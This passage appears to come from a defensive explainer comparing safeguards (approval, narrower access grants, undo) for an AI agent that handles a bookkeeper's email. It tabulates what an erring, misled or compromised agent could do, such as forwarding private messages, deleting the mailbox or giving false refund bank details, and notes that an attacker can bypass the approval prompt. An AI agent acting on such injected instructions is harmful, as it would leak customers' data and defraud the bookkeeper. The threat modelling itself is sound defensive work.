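| None | Deletes the mailbox permanently | Forwards private messages to the attacker, then deletes the originals | The attacker copies all 20,000 messages, writes to customers as the bookkeeper and deletes the mailbox |
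| Approval only | Deletes the mailbox, if the bookkeeper approves | Forwards private messages, if the bookkeeper approves | The same as with no safeguards, because the attacker bypasses the prompt |
| Narrower grant only | Sends reminders to customers who have paid | Gives the bookkeeper an attacker's bank details for a refund | The attacker copies the 600 invoice messages and sends needless reminders |
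| Undo only | Sends a private message to the wrong customer, if nobody cancels it in time | Forwards private messages, if nobody cancels them in time | The attacker copies all 20,000 messages, but can't delete them permanently |
| All three | Sends a needless reminder, if the bookkeeper approves it and nobody cancels it | Gives the bookkeeper an attacker's bank details for a refund | The attacker copies the 600 invoice messages and sends needless reminders, if nobody cancels them |

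The narrower grant makes the largest difference. It is the only safeguard that reduces what a compromised agent can copy, and it also removes the agent's ability to delete mail. None of the three safeguards stops a misled agent from giving the bookkeeper false bank details, because the agent does this in an ordinary answer. The bookkeeper has to check the details with the customer.

Approval would work better if the server sent the request to the bookkeeper's phone, where an attacker on the computer couldn't bypass it. The narrower grant makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer reply to a customer who disputes a bill. But the bookkeeper now has only reminders to approve, perhaps 20 a day, few enough to read properly.
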